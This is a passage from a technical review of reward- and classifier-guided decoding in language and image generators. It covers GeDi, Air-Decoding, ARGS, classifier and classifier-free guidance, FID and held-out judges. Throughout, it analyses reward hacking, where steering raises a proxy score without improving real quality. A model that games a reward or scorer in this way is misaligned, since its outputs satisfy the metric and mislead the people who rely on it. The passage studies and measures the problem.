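| Topic | GeDi | 94.3% | 104 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| Topic | Air-Decoding, larger generator | 94.3% | 22 | 3.93 | 3.94 |

These figures put GeDi at a disadvantage because its exponent was 160 for sentiment and 150 for topics, at least five times the usual 30. At that strength, GeDi wrote "Enchantment of enchanting Art Deco enchanting enchanting" when it should have praised a film. DExperts produced a negative book review that repeated "waste of time" and its variants until the text ended.

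Air-Decoding also uses two modes of a language model, but it replaces each of their probabilities P with −1/ln P before applying Bayes' rule. This keeps the tokens in the same order within each mode but brings their values closer together, so "good" now gets 0.667 and "of" 0.46. With this change, perplexity stayed within a stable range as the strength rose, instead of climbing steadily as it did before. Diversity still declined slowly, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.608 to 0.551 between strengths of 10 and 140.

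The improvement comes partly from weaker steering at the same nominal strength. The change shrinks the logarithmic gap between "good" and "of" to 42% of its original size, so a nominal strength of 140 acts on this pair like a strength of about 58 without the change. But Zhong and colleagues also found that, of the 200 most likely tokens after strong steering, about 10% ranked in the top 200 for both the generator and the classifier with the change, compared with 1% without it. This suggests that in a collapsed text, the program was mostly choosing words that the generator alone would have been unlikely to produce.

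That could hardly happen in DExperts as Liu and colleagues ran it, or in reward-augmented decoding, because both discard the generator's unlikely tokens before steering. This may be why the curves for these two methods change gradually, while Zhong and colleagues found a sudden drop.

### Scoring an unfinished text

Token reweighting needs a score after every token, whereas best-of-n scores only complete texts. Many reward models are trained only on comparisons between finished replies. ARGS, a widely used baseline, nevertheless uses such a model to score the unfinished reply with each candidate token appended, then adds that score to the token's log probability.

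Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model trained this way can fit the data perfectly and still give unfinished texts arbitrary scores, because the training loss contains only the scores of complete texts. In their extreme example, the model scores every unfinished text zero and the complete text correctly. Generation then has no guidance until the last token, when it is too late to change much.

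The theorem describes what training permits, and real networks may behave better. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested one reward model on 50 prompts by scoring partial replies after successive blocks of tokens. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Some of that increase is automatic, because a longer beginning contains more of the text that the final score rates. The correlation after the first block matters most for steering, because early tokens influence the rest of the text. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between prompts, while steering depends on differences between candidates for the same prompt.

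Training on beginnings, as FUDGE does, solves the basic problem. Rashid and colleagues train reward models in a similar way. If one reply beats another, they assume that its first i tokens also beat the other's first i tokens, for every i. With unlimited data, the difference between two beginnings' scores reflects how often a reply with the first beginning beats a reply with the second. In their tests, this worked better than ARGS and about as well as fine-tuning the generator. Deng and Raffel also train on every beginning but give longer ones more weight, so in a 20-token text the final score counts 20 times as much as the first.

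*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proves that even a well-trained model of this kind can reject the start of the best text. Suppose one opening leads to a superb reply one time in ten and to a poor one otherwise, while another always leads to a decent reply. The second opening leads to the better reply nine times in ten, so it scores higher. This is reasonable if the user wants typical good replies, and at s = 1 Bayes' rule requires an average over possible endings, but it is a mistake if the user wants the single best reply.

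Some scores fall simply because a text is incomplete. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that a good partial answer can score below a worse one because it stops in the middle of a word. When GeDi steered GPT-2 away from toxicity, GPT-2 sometimes produced very short texts that broke off mid-sentence. The classifier correctly judged these texts non-toxic, but they were useless. According to *GeDi*, this probably happened because the classifier couldn't be confident that a text was harmless until it had ended, so ending it early raised the score. The team solved this by adding a bias towards "non-toxic", equivalent to a prior probability of about 88%.

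### Broken text or a fooled classifier

To tell a loss of fluency from a fooled classifier, a study needs the steering score, an independent measure of the attribute and a separate measure of fluency, ideally at several strengths. Most of the experiments above don't report the steering score, and their attribute measures vary in independence. The sentiment judge in Deng and Raffel's tests was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled film reviews that was also used to train their reward model. *GeDi* explains that two models trained on the same examples can pick up the same accidental patterns, in which case the judge gives high scores to the outputs that fool the guide. For its topic experiments, the *GeDi* team trained the guide on one half of the data and the judge on the other.

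Human ratings of both attribute and fluency can distinguish degeneration from fooling the classifier, even without the steering score. In the topic rows of Zhong and colleagues' table, GeDi and Air-Decoding have the same accuracy and nearly the same human relevance (3.83 and 3.93), but GeDi's fluency is 2.42 and Air-Decoding's is 3.94. GeDi's texts were badly written but still on topic, which is degeneration with little sign that anything fooled the classifier, although the generators differed in size. The sentiment rows are less clear. GeDi's accuracy is only 2.6 points below Air-Decoding's, but its relevance is 0.65 lower on a five-point scale. The external classifier may have classified strings of cheerful words as positive when people did not, or the annotators may have marked down text they couldn't follow.

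A simple baseline in Yang and Klein's topic experiment comes closer to exploitation. It added a fixed bonus to each word on the topic list, and often repeated those words. Its texts covered the topic with less variety than unsteered ones, as the number of related words from outside the list fell from 0.22 to 0.14 per text. People rated the texts' fluency at 2.50 out of 5 but judged 49% of them to be on topic. Perplexity improved from 37.1 to 33.8, so a researcher who checked only perplexity and the listed words would have seen success on both.

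Few recent experiments report both the steering score and an independent judgement of the output. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reshape a reward model's scores to favour replies above a threshold set for each prompt. Both measures improved: average reward rose, and GPT-4 rated the replies as wins or ties against competing methods in more than 66% of comparisons on average. The paper also reports that reward hacking occurs in inference-time alignment methods and that capping the reward reduces it. But it counts both inferior and incoherent outputs as reward hacking, so the term doesn't distinguish a fooled classifier from broken text.

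*TESS 2* (2025) steers a diffusion language model with a reward model's gradient instead of reweighting tokens, but it clearly shows the reward score diverging from the quality of the text. At a guidance weight of 0.25, the model gained 3 points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model compares replies. At much higher weights, it produced mostly dashes, which the reward model still scored highly. This output is both degenerate and fooling, because it has none of the helpfulness that the reward is supposed to measure. Token reweighting would be less likely to produce such text if it chose only among the generator's 20 most likely tokens, since a dash would have to be among them at nearly every step.

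Reweighting can still reveal a reward model's mistakes in a deliberate search. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses guided decoding to steer an already aligned generator towards good replies that the reward model scores too low and bad replies that it scores too high.

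## Image experiments: classifier guidance in diffusion models

Text steering mostly went wrong when researchers made it too strong, but in the best-known image experiments the guidance was at first too weak. At s = 1, the strength that Bayes' theorem prescribes, the classifier assigned moderate probability to the requested class, but Dhariwal and Nichol's images did not look like that class. Increasing the strength tenfold improved the images.

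### How far one step moves the image

At each of the roughly 250 denoising steps, the generator predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next image. Guidance adds s · Σ · g to the mean, where s is the guidance scale and g is the gradient of the classifier's log probability for the requested class, such as a corgi. The program then draws the next image from the shifted normal distribution.

The factor Σ comes from a short calculation. Near μ, the classifier's log probability is roughly a constant plus (x − μ) · g, and the generator's log probability is −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) plus a constant. Adding the two and completing the square gives

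−½ (x − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − Σg) + constant

This is the same bell curve, now centred on μ + Σg. The approximation holds if the classifier's log probability is nearly linear across the curve's width, which requires small steps and a smooth classifier. A classifier with fine ripples, like those in the theory above, would not meet that condition.

Suppose a pixel value has a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 0.02). If the gradient there is 5, the mean moves by 0.002 at s = 1, a tenth of the standard deviation. At s = 10 it moves by 0.02, a full standard deviation. A single shift at s = 1 is small compared with the random noise in that step, but shifts in the same direction add up over 250 steps.

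### The metrics

Judging tens of thousands of images by eye is impractical, so researchers rely on automatic metrics. Most of these metrics use Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

To compute FID, the distance between generated and real images that appeared earlier, a program feeds 50,000 generated images and a set of real ones through Inception-v3. It records 2,048 numbers per image from the layer just before the classification, and fits a normal distribution to each set. With m for the means, C for the covariance matrices, and subscripts r and g for real and generated images,

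FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature this would reduce to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. FID therefore gets worse if the images are wrong on average, and also if they vary too little. Fifty thousand flawless but similar corgis would have a terrible FID.

The Inception Score compares the classifier's probabilities for one image, p(y|x), with its average over all the images, p(y):

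IS = exp(average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the Inception Score runs from 1 to 1,000. It reaches 1,000 when the classifier assigns every image to a single class with probability 1 and every class appears equally often. The calculation uses no real images, so a generator that had memorized a few good pictures per class would still score well.

Precision (realism) and recall (variety) measure separately the two things that FID combines.

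### Scale 1 and scale 10

Dhariwal and Nichol tested classifier guidance on two diffusion models that generate 256×256 images. One was trained on ImageNet without labels, and the other took the class label as an input.

| Generator | s | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without labels | 0 | 26.2 | 40 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 33 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
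| Without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 95 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | 0 | 10.9 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.6 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.1 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the generator without labels, raising the guidance strength s from 1 to 10 increased the classifier's probability for the requested class from about 50% to nearly 100%, and the images requested as corgis now looked like corgis. The proxy score and the target quality rose together, so this isn't exploitation as defined here, even though s = 10 sounds extreme.

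At s = 1, guidance raised FID from 26.2 to 33.0 and lowered precision, although in theory it should have left FID unchanged. If each class is sampled as often as it occurs, exact Bayesian sampling reproduces the unguided distribution, since the sum of p(y) · p(x|y) over all classes is p(x). The classifier's errors or the step-by-step approximation must have caused the difference.

One possible reason that multiplying a faulty gradient by ten helps is that part of the gradient keeps its direction from step to step while the rest fluctuates. The fluctuating part largely cancels over 250 steps, as the ripples did earlier, while the steady part accumulates. At s = 1, the steady part may have been too weak to determine the picture's subject while its overall layout was still forming. Dhariwal and Nichol don't test this explanation, and their results would fit others too.

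For the generator with labels, raising s from 1 to 10 doubled FID, from 4.59 to 9.11. Precision kept rising while recall fell from 0.52 to 0.32, so the worse FID may reflect less variety rather than the familiar decline in picture quality past a peak. Results on sFID, a variant whose features track where things are in the image, make that explanation less certain. It worsened from 5.25 to 10.93 for the same generator. For the generator without labels, it worsened from 6.35 at s = 0 to 10.40 at s = 10, even though ordinary FID halved. Odd layouts would produce that pattern, but sFID also measures variety, so it can't show whether the pictures themselves got worse.

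Some of these scores are higher than those of real photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, computed the same metrics for 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The photographs had an Inception Score of 232 and a precision of 0.75, compared with 284 and 0.88 for the guided images at s = 10. Scores above those of real photographs mean that the generated images are easier to classify than real ones. A large s favors such images, but their higher scores aren't evidence of realism.

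### Was it an adversarial attack?

Dhariwal and Nichol write that they could raise the scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". Their evidence is the sample images and the metrics above.

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans pointed out that guidance can be read as a gradient attack on a classifier. They also worried that, because FID and the Inception Score are based on a classifier too, guidance might improve these scores "simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers".

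The two positions are compatible. Dhariwal and Nichol deny that guidance fails visibly, for example by producing static that the classifier labels a corgi. Their sampler has some protection against that, because the classifier was trained on noisy images and each step adds fresh noise that blurs fine patterns. Ho and Salimans ask whether part of the measured improvement is spurious. An image could look like a corgi to anyone and still contain faint patterns that raise its score.

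For that to happen, a pattern that scores well with the guidance classifier would also have to score well with Inception-v3, a different network trained on the same kind of labels. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, give some idea of how far such effects carry over. They generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, an older type of image generator, and optimized a sampling weight for each image to minimize the FID of the weighted collection. They then drew 50,000 images according to the weights, so only the selection of images changed. They measured the result with FID and with the same distance computed from other networks' features.

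| Network that supplies the features | Change for faces | Change for photographs of places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 (used to choose the images) | −66% | −72% |
| ResNet-50, also an ImageNet classifier | −37% | −39% |
| SwAV, trained without class labels | −13% | −17% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | −4% | −11% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear difference between the images with large and small weights, even though a drop of 60% would normally count as a breakthrough. About half of the spurious gain carried over to the other ImageNet classifier, and very little to CLIP. Switching to a different evaluation model therefore helps much less if that model was trained on the same labels.

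The heatmaps suggest why the trick works on faces. ImageNet has no "face" class, so FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where the classifier found things like seat belts and bow ties. The result applies less to Dhariwal and Nichol, who were generating ImageNet classes. Getting the class content right was part of their goal, so a better FID is more likely to reflect a real improvement.

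A second experiment is closer to guidance because a classifier helps produce the images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a generator, Projected FastGAN, on faces, using feedback from a network that had learned to classify ImageNet. Its FID was about the same as StyleGAN2's, but its faces were visibly more distorted, and it scored worse on the CLIP-based distance. The researchers suspect that using an ImageNet classifier during sampling would interfere with FID in a similar way, but they did not test this.

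### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans addressed their concern by removing the classifier. In their method, classifier-free guidance, a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a class label. The training program hides the label in a random share of the examples. Hiding it in 10% or 20% of them worked about equally well, and hiding it in 50% worked worse.

To generate an image, the program runs the network twice at each step, with the label y and without it, and extrapolates from the second noise estimate through the first:

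ε̃ = ε(x_t, y) + w · (ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t))

If the estimates for one pixel value are 0.50 with the label and 0.40 without it, then w = 3 gives 0.80. At w = 0 the estimate without the label has no effect, and the program samples from the ordinary labelled generator.

The difference between the two estimates does the work of a guidance gradient. Rearranging the earlier formula for ∇ log p(x|a), with the class y as the attribute, gives

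∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

Up to a known factor, each noise estimate approximates one term on the right. The pair therefore contains an implicit classifier, although nobody trained one separately.

The table gives results for 128×128 ImageNet images with 256 steps.

| w | FID | Inception Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377 |
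| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The curve has the same shape as with a classifier. A little guidance improves both metrics, while more keeps raising the Inception Score but worsens FID. The best FID was 2.43, better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached at this size. However, this method runs the network twice per step. With half as many steps, which makes the computation comparable, its best FID was 3.02, so the two methods performed about equally.

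From this, Ho and Salimans conclude that a generator can score highly on classifier-based metrics without attacking a classifier. They also argue that a neural network's noise estimates are unconstrained, so the difference between two of them is generally not the gradient of any function, including a classifier's log probability.

The mathematical argument is the weaker of the two. It depends on the network's errors, since the difference between the estimates approaches the gradient of the implicit classifier as the estimates become more accurate. Best-of-n also shows that fooling a classifier doesn't require its gradient.

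The experiment is more convincing, but it addresses a narrower question than the one Ho and Salimans raised. It shows that such scores are possible without classifier gradients. Part of the score from Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance might still come from patterns that people can't see, because two methods can reach the same FID in different ways. Inception-v3 also scored the new images, so its blind spots affect both sets of results.

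### How much a better FID is worth

Small differences in FID have since become even harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report an FID of 1.68 for real validation photographs, and several recent generators score better. Yet in pairwise comparisons, people still preferred the real photographs to images from the strongest generator tested.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a generator to minimize FID directly, which lowered it from 3.31 to 0.81. They then tuned the same generator on the features of SigLIP, a newer network that matches images with text. FID worsened to 7.71, but the objects in the pictures had better structure than in the version with the lowest FID.

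A worse FID is also inconclusive. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compares metrics for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image generator. Stronger classifier-free guidance improves the generator's score from ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, but steadily worsens its FID against the everyday photographs in the COCO collection. Extra denoising steps also improved ImageReward and worsened FID, and Lee and Kim examined that case to find out why. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from a single direction in Inception-v3's features, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object. The generated images had moved further towards the simple end than COCO's photographs. Guidance probably does something similar, in which case the rise from 2.43 to 21.53 in Ho and Salimans's table is weak evidence that individual images got worse.

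### Distortion with no separate classifier to fool

Images eventually get worse as the guidance weight w increases. Ho and Salimans noticed that colours became saturated at w = 3, and later work has measured the problem in larger generators. Most of these later papers use ω = 1 + w as the guidance weight, so ω = 1 means no extra guidance.

In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate images for 10,000 COCO captions, with ten network evaluations per image.

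| ω | CLIP score | ImageReward | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.711 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.835 | 16.9 |
| 6 | 0.317 | 0.586 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 0.304 | −0.142 | 17.7 |
| 15 | 0.290 | −0.659 | 20.3 |

Beyond ω = 4, even the image's match with its caption (the CLIP score) declines, although guidance is meant to improve it. FID changes little at first, rising by less than a point between ω = 4 and 10, while ImageReward drops from 0.835 to below zero.

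*Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) describes severe oversaturation and areas that flatten into uniform colour at a still higher weight, ω = 100.

Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. Jin and colleagues found that stronger guidance increases the latents' vector length, and that longer latents decode into more saturated images. The formula above extrapolates along a straight line, so it readily overshoots. Their alternative rotates the estimate towards the prompt and limits its length. At ω = 15 it kept ImageReward at 0.940 and FID at 16.8. When they kept the limit on length but removed the cap on the angle of rotation, ImageReward fell to −0.782 at ω = 8, so limiting length isn't enough by itself.

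They also give an example that helps distinguish distortion from a fooled classifier. Suppose two classes are normal distributions with variance 1, centred on 1 and −1. A point at 1,000 belongs to the first class with near certainty, but no real sample would be there. The classifier is still correct, because it estimates only which of the two classes a point came from, not whether the point is plausible.

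A perfect classifier wouldn't push samples nearly that far, though. In this example, the gradient of its log probability is 2/(1 + e^(2x)), which shrinks quickly as x grows. Multiplying the first class's density by p(y|x)^w moves its most probable point from 1 to only about 1.7 at w = 10, and to about 2.5 at w = 100. Severe distortion therefore probably requires another source of error.

Large step sizes may be one cause of oversaturation. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) analyses guidance as a problem in numerical computation. In a simplified model, the solver causes oversaturation when it covers the whole path in one step, and the exact guided process doesn't have this oversaturation. Changing one coefficient in the update reduced saturation without extra computation and improved FID in all nine settings tested.

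Another candidate is error in the generator's own estimates. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) shows how guidance can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. For example, if the points form a round cloud centred on the origin, an error that makes every point circle the origin leaves the cloud as a whole unchanged, so it has no effect on what the generator produces. But if guidance shifts the cloud three units to the right, the same circular motion carries the whole cloud upwards, away from where it should be.

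Luo and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can affect guided output even when they don't change the unguided distributions. For one class of mixtures of normal distributions, such errors eventually account for most of the divergence between the guided output and what exact estimates would give. They also cite an earlier one-dimensional example in which the estimates are arbitrarily accurate on average, but strong guidance still sends samples outside the range of the data. On CIFAR-10, filtering out the circulating part of the error seemed to help objects keep their structure, though the evidence for this consists of example pictures.

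The distortion doesn't depend on class information. Autoguidance extrapolates from a weaker version of the generator towards the stronger one. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that autoguided images become oversaturated once the guidance scale passes about 2. A component that only lengthens or shortens the estimate made up 50–60% of the correction's length. Removing it let the scale reach 2.5 to 3 before the images became oversaturated.

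The explanations from step size and circulating errors don't require that a classifier be exploited, although one could still describe all this as exploitation of an implicit classifier, since any two noise estimates define one. When a *classifier-guided* image is garish or warped at a high s, the distortion alone is therefore poor evidence that the steering has fooled the classifier, because the same distortion could have happened without one.

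Newer metrics don't reliably catch the damage either. *Guidance Matters* (2026) used images from Stable Diffusion XL to test several models that predict which images people will prefer. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the score from one of them, HPS v2, rose from 31.45 at ω = 5.5 to 32.60 at ω = 20, although the image had begun to deteriorate. According to the paper, people tend to like vivid colours, so models trained on their choices give higher scores to more saturated images.

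ImageReward also rose over this range, whereas it fell steeply in Jin and colleagues' experiment. The experiments used different generators, and *Guidance Matters* used 50 steps in its standard settings, while Jin's experiment used ten. If coarse steps cause part of the distortion, as Zhang argues, Jin's images would have been much more distorted at the same ω, perhaps enough to lower their ImageReward scores.

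*Guidance Matters* built a guidance method that raises preference scores without improving the images. It also compared eight guidance methods with ordinary classifier-free guidance at a matched effective strength. All eight won less often than they had against the default setting, so part of their apparent advantage came from stronger guidance.

A classifier can also accept an image because guidance has already distorted it. *ASCG* (2026), which uses guidance to keep unwanted content out of images, describes how a high guidance scale can reduce an image to noise. NudeNet, a nudity detector, then labels the noise as safe because it contains no recognizable human features. The label is correct about nudity, but the image is unusable. *ASCG* therefore trains its own classifier with a separate class for images with colour artifacts.

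## Checks by judges that took no part in the steering

A classifier's score rises both when steering works and when steering exploits the classifier, so a held-out judge has to score the same outputs. This judge is a person or model that took no part in the steering. The steering therefore had no chance to select for that judge's particular mistakes.

A held-out judge reveals less the more its errors correlate with the classifier's. In the earlier case of 100 equally good samples with random scoring errors, the winner's score was about 2.5 points too high on average. If the held-out judge's errors are normally distributed, the same size as the classifier's, and have correlation ρ with them, the judge overrates the winner by 2.5ρ on average. At ρ = 0, its scores show no improvement, and the gap between the two scores is the full 2.5 points. At ρ = 0.5, its scores show an improvement of 1.25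 that doesn't exist. At ρ = 1, there is no gap because both scores are too high by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues recently found a gap between the reward and GPT-4's ratings in text generation. They ran ARGS, the token-reweighting baseline described earlier, at four strengths from 0.5 to 2. They saw no reward hacking at 0.5, but at higher strengths the average reward rose while the share of replies that GPT-4 rated as wins or ties dropped below 40%. They distinguish this from over-steering, where the text degenerates and the reward also falls. Tracking only the reward would therefore reveal over-steering but not reward hacking.

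In robot control, task outcomes can be used to check the steering. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. As with text, best-of-n favours candidates with over-optimistic scores, so the study also counts the episodes that complete the task safely and those that break a constraint.

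### Judges that share their mistakes

Two language models that both get a question wrong often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

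Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed, so a stronger held-out judge isn't necessarily more independent. Kim and colleagues also used single models' answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones.

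Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If k judges are about equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average carries roughly as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.39 would be worth fewer than three.

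A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Possible causes include shared training data and literal readings of the grading rules, but the study couldn't separate them.

All of these correlations come from ordinary outputs, whereas steering favors the outputs that one particular classifier scores highest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how other judges score such outputs. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences, giving 25 reward models per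 task and size. On ordinary test pairs from a summarization task and a dialogue task, accuracy within each set of 25 had a standard deviation below one percentage point.

Reward models disagreed about outputs chosen by best-of-n. The reward model that had picked an output rated it highest, as expected. Reward models that started from the same pretrained copy also rated it highly, while those from a different copy rated it significantly lower. Larger models still showed this gap. When two reward models from different copies each chose the best of 16 candidates, they chose different ones more than half the time.

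A judge that shares the classifier's pretraining misses part of the exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this happened in an earlier test, in which other researchers trained the steering and measuring models on separate parts of the preference data but built both on models with the same pretraining data. Changing the pretraining seed doesn't remove every shared error, though. All of Eisenstein and colleagues' own reward models gave a high score to one long reply that didn't answer the question. Their largest evaluation model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so they added a judge that wasn't.

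### Less toxic text, and less text about some people

The most thorough check by human judges in this literature concerns toxicity. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, took a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and made it less toxic in three ways:

- PPLM pushed the generator's hidden states along the gradient of a small toxicity classifier.
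- An output filter drew up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a second classifier, based on the language model BERT, scored below 0.01. If none passed, it kept the lowest-scoring one.
- A training filter removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training data, and a new model learned from the rest. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents.

Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector, scored the generated texts. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 texts, each 20 tokens long, is toxic. It also gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings on a separate set of longer texts.

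| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 87% | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% | 0.59 |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% | 0.35 |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% | 0.30 |
| All three | 1% | 8% | 0.49 |

Perspective wasn't used in PPLM or the output filter, but it was used to select the documents for the training filter, so it isn't a held-out judge for the last two rows. Its independence is limited even for PPLM, because PPLM's classifier was trained on comments that Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, had released for a competition.

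People provided the independent check. At least three annotators rated each text, with 300 texts per method. Average human-rated toxicity fell too, and it fell roughly in step with Perspective's scores. The classifiers were therefore not simply fooled, since steering and filtering did make the text less toxic. The annotators also found the texts about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so degeneration doesn't explain the result. (Welbl and colleagues had removed PPLM's most repetitive samples first.)

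Among the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75, people found a smaller share toxic as the interventions got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false alarms. One, a description of a Belgian-style ale with "a hint of spiciness", scored 0.90. With all three methods combined, only three texts in this range were left to rate.

This is evidence against exploitation, because a fooling output here would be a toxic text with a *low* score. False alarms make up a larger share of the high scores whenever toxic texts become rarer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 80 toxic texts and 9 harmless ones, so about nine in ten alarms are right. If steering leaves only 5 toxic texts without exploiting the detector, the same detector flags 4 of them and about 10 harmless ones, so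 fewer than a third of its alarms are right.

Most texts from the treated models had low scores, so the average human rating mainly reflects those texts. If many of them had been toxic, the average would not have fallen as it did. The BERT classifier's agreement with people was 0.59 before filtering and 0.62 after. It would probably have dropped if the filter had mostly selected BERT's mistakes.

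The strictest training filter changed which texts were flagged as toxic, and none of the toxicity scores measured this damage. Classifiers often treat words for minority groups as signs of toxicity. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 4.1% of the original model's contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% after the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts containing the word and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear.

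A filter that relies on such scores also removes harmless text. Welbl and colleagues found that filtered models were worse at predicting text about and by all the groups they tested. The decline was larger for text about actresses than about actors, and larger for text about Asian, African and Hispanic Americans than about European Americans. It was also larger for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. The original model already predicted the African-American English tweets less well because its training data contained very little text of that kind.

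These losses come from the training filter. For the output filter the same measurement found almost nothing, with losses that differed little between groups, but Welbl and colleagues prove that it could hardly have found anything. Let the filter accept every text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering can then reduce the probability of a text x by at most a factor of ε:

p_filtered(x) ≥ ε · p(x)

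The usual loss is the negative log probability divided by the number of tokens n, so it can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and n = 100, the limit is about 0.18 per token, roughly the increase that the strictest training filter caused on the least toxic documents. A filter could therefore make every 100-token text about actresses a hundred million times rarer and still look mild by this measure. A held-out measure can miss the harm in question even if it is completely independent of the classifier.

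Human ratings changed one conclusion. After the strictest training filter, Perspective flagged text as toxic more often for prompts in African-American English than for the other dialect (22% against 14%). The human ratings averaged 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the averages, so they showed no clear difference. Human judges are imperfect too, and these raters' agreement with each other was only fair. It was unclear, for example, whether quoting an insult to reject it should count as toxic.

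Some of the fall in the automatic scores probably came from removing harmless text that the classifiers scored as toxic. That part is exploitation as defined here, although it happened alongside a real improvement. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering scores that are already close to zero would make the text less toxic to human readers.

### Images that satisfy the reward and nobody else

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* (ICML 2026) gives the generator and the reward conflicting targets. The generator is a flow-map sampler, a relative of diffusion models that can cover many denoising steps in one jump. It receives one ImageNet class, such as "panda", while the gradient of the preference model HPS v2 pulls the image towards a text prompt for another class, such as "lion". The study covers 50 pairs of classes, some close in meaning and some far apart, as measured by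 CLIP's representation of their names.

Steering worked when the classes were close. When steering went from panda to lion, a held-out classifier, one not used for steering, gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. Beyond a certain distance between classes, the steering reward stayed high at about 0.34, close to its value when class and prompt matched, but two held-out classifiers gave the wanted class a probability of only about 0.14. ImageReward scored these images −0.71, compared with +0.30 for matched ones. In the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, the images lay far from both classes.

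So the images had left the original class without reaching the wanted one. The pattern was the same when PickScore, a different preference model, provided the steering reward, so a quirk of HPS v2 is an unlikely explanation. The average probability of 0.14 is still far above the one in a thousand expected from random guessing among ImageNet's classes. It could come from faint traces of the wanted class in every image, or from a few images that succeeded while most failed.

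According to the study, all four of its checks share a "CLIP-style pretraining ecosystem" and are only proxies for the truth. This matters more for the successes than for the failures. Judges that share the reward's mistakes tend to accept images that the reward scores highly, so the 0.81 for lions could be inflated. In the failing group, the judges rejected the images despite whatever they share with the reward, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. But they might also have rejected odd-looking lions that a person would have recognized, and only human ratings could rule that out. The results come from a single generator.

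The study also tried changing the target of the steering. Instead of the reward r alone, the program maximizes

r + λπ

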